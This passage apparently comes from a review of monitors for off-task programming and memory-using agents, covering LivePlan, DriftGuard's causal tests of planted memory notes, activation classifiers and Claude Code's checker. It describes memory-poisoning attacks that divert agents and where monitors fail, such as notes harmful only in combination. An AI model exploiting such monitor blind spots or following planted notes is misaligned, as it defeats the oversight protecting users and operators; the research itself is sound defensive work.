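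*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) presents LivePlan, a monitor built on these two methods. It raises an alarm if the agent loops, skips a phase or spends too long in one. A language model then usually suggests what to do next. The rules take a few milliseconds to check and always give the same result on the same run.

By these rules, 78 per cent of ordinary runs on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 86 per cent on the harder SWE-bench Pro contained drift. The three agents failed about half of the Verified tasks on average, so at least 36 per cent of the flagged Verified runs must have succeeded. LivePlan therefore measures inefficiency more than departure from the task. It would probably have caught the agent that kept waiting for Alex Turner, but it would not flag a trading agent that buys the wrong stocks in the usual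 order.

The advice still helped. On SWE-bench Pro, the share of tasks solved rose from 21.8 to 34.1 per cent with DeepSeek-V3 and from 52.5 to 58.0 per cent with MiniMax-M2.5. But a version that gave advice every five steps, whether or not anything was wrong, turned 44 previously successful runs into failures across the three agents, compared with 11 for LivePlan. Some of these runs would have failed anyway, because an agent's results vary from run to run, but the gap suggests that unnecessary advice can do harm.

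### Causal tests of memory

Some agents keep notes from earlier tasks and retrieve a few at each step. A false or planted note can divert the agent, and several notes may look equally suspicious. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, find the culprit by experiment:

1. Return to the point just before the agent acts.
2. Rewrite one note to remove any suspected harmful instruction, and leave the others alone.
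3. Let the agent continue with the original note and with the rewritten one.
4. Check whether the rewriting changed the agent's next action, stopped an attack, prevented a rule violation or rescued the task.

This is a matched comparison like MELON's, but it changes a note instead of hiding the task. Replaying the rest of the run for every note is too slow for live use, so Pan and colleagues did it in advance and trained a language model to predict the results. The table gives this predictor's scores when the agent used GPT-5.6 Luna. The last column is calculated from the second and fourth.

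| Benchmark | Notes that caused drift | AUROC | Recall at a 10% false positive rate | Precision at that setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 0.94 | 67% | 31% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 0.94 | 73% | 46% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 0.83 | 55% | 19% |

Even with an AUROC of 0.94, more than half of the alarms at that setting would be false. Pan and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the precision averaged across all levels of recall. Random guessing would score the base rate. On MPBench, DriftGuard scored 0.24, while Claude Opus 5 scored 0.13 even with worked examples in its prompt.

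DriftGuard added 1.5 seconds per task, while an LLM that inspected the notes directly added 8.5. It tests one note at a time, so it can miss notes that are harmful only in combination. It also has nothing to examine when an agent drifts for reasons unrelated to its memory.

### Classifiers on activations

Operators who have a model's weights can read its internal activations instead of its text. In 2024, Abdelnabi and colleagues did this to detect task drift caused by planted instructions. They trained a classifier on the difference between the model's activations before and after it read outside text.

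Later work suggests that classifiers of this general type may not work well on new data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones using a model's activations. The classifiers were over 98 per cent accurate on new prompts from the collections used in training, but between 0 and 43 per cent accurate on harmful prompts from two other collections.

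The classifiers had learned the form of the prompts more than their meaning. When the researchers replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread, the classifiers still labeled most of the prompts harmful. A simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases did nearly as well on the original collections.

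These experiments tested harmful prompts, not agents going off-task. Comparing activations before and after the model reads the outside text might cancel some of the misleading differences, as using a matched pair of texts does, but Wang and colleagues did not test that design.

### Why the figures do not form a ranking

The test sets differ too much to rank these monitors by their scores. TrajAD was tested on errors that a language model had inserted into half of the runs, while DriftGuard was tested on detecting a small minority of harmful notes. Recall can also measure different things. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), LLM judges had a recall of 35 to 65 per cent on 292 runs of web agents, but this was the share of successful runs that they identified.

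Results can differ widely even for one product. Claude Code's checker missed 17 per cent of unwanted actions in Anthropic's test and 54 per cent in the test by Yang and colleagues. The tests used different versions of the checker. More importantly, Anthropic collected actions that an employee had rejected or somebody had flagged later, whereas most of the violations in Yang and colleagues' test were of rules that the checker had never been given.

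A fair comparison requires running the monitors on the same steps. Naagarajan and Streif came close with their customer-service runs, where text distance did worse than both activations and a simple count of steps. But they tested only one small model on those runs and did not include an LLM judge.
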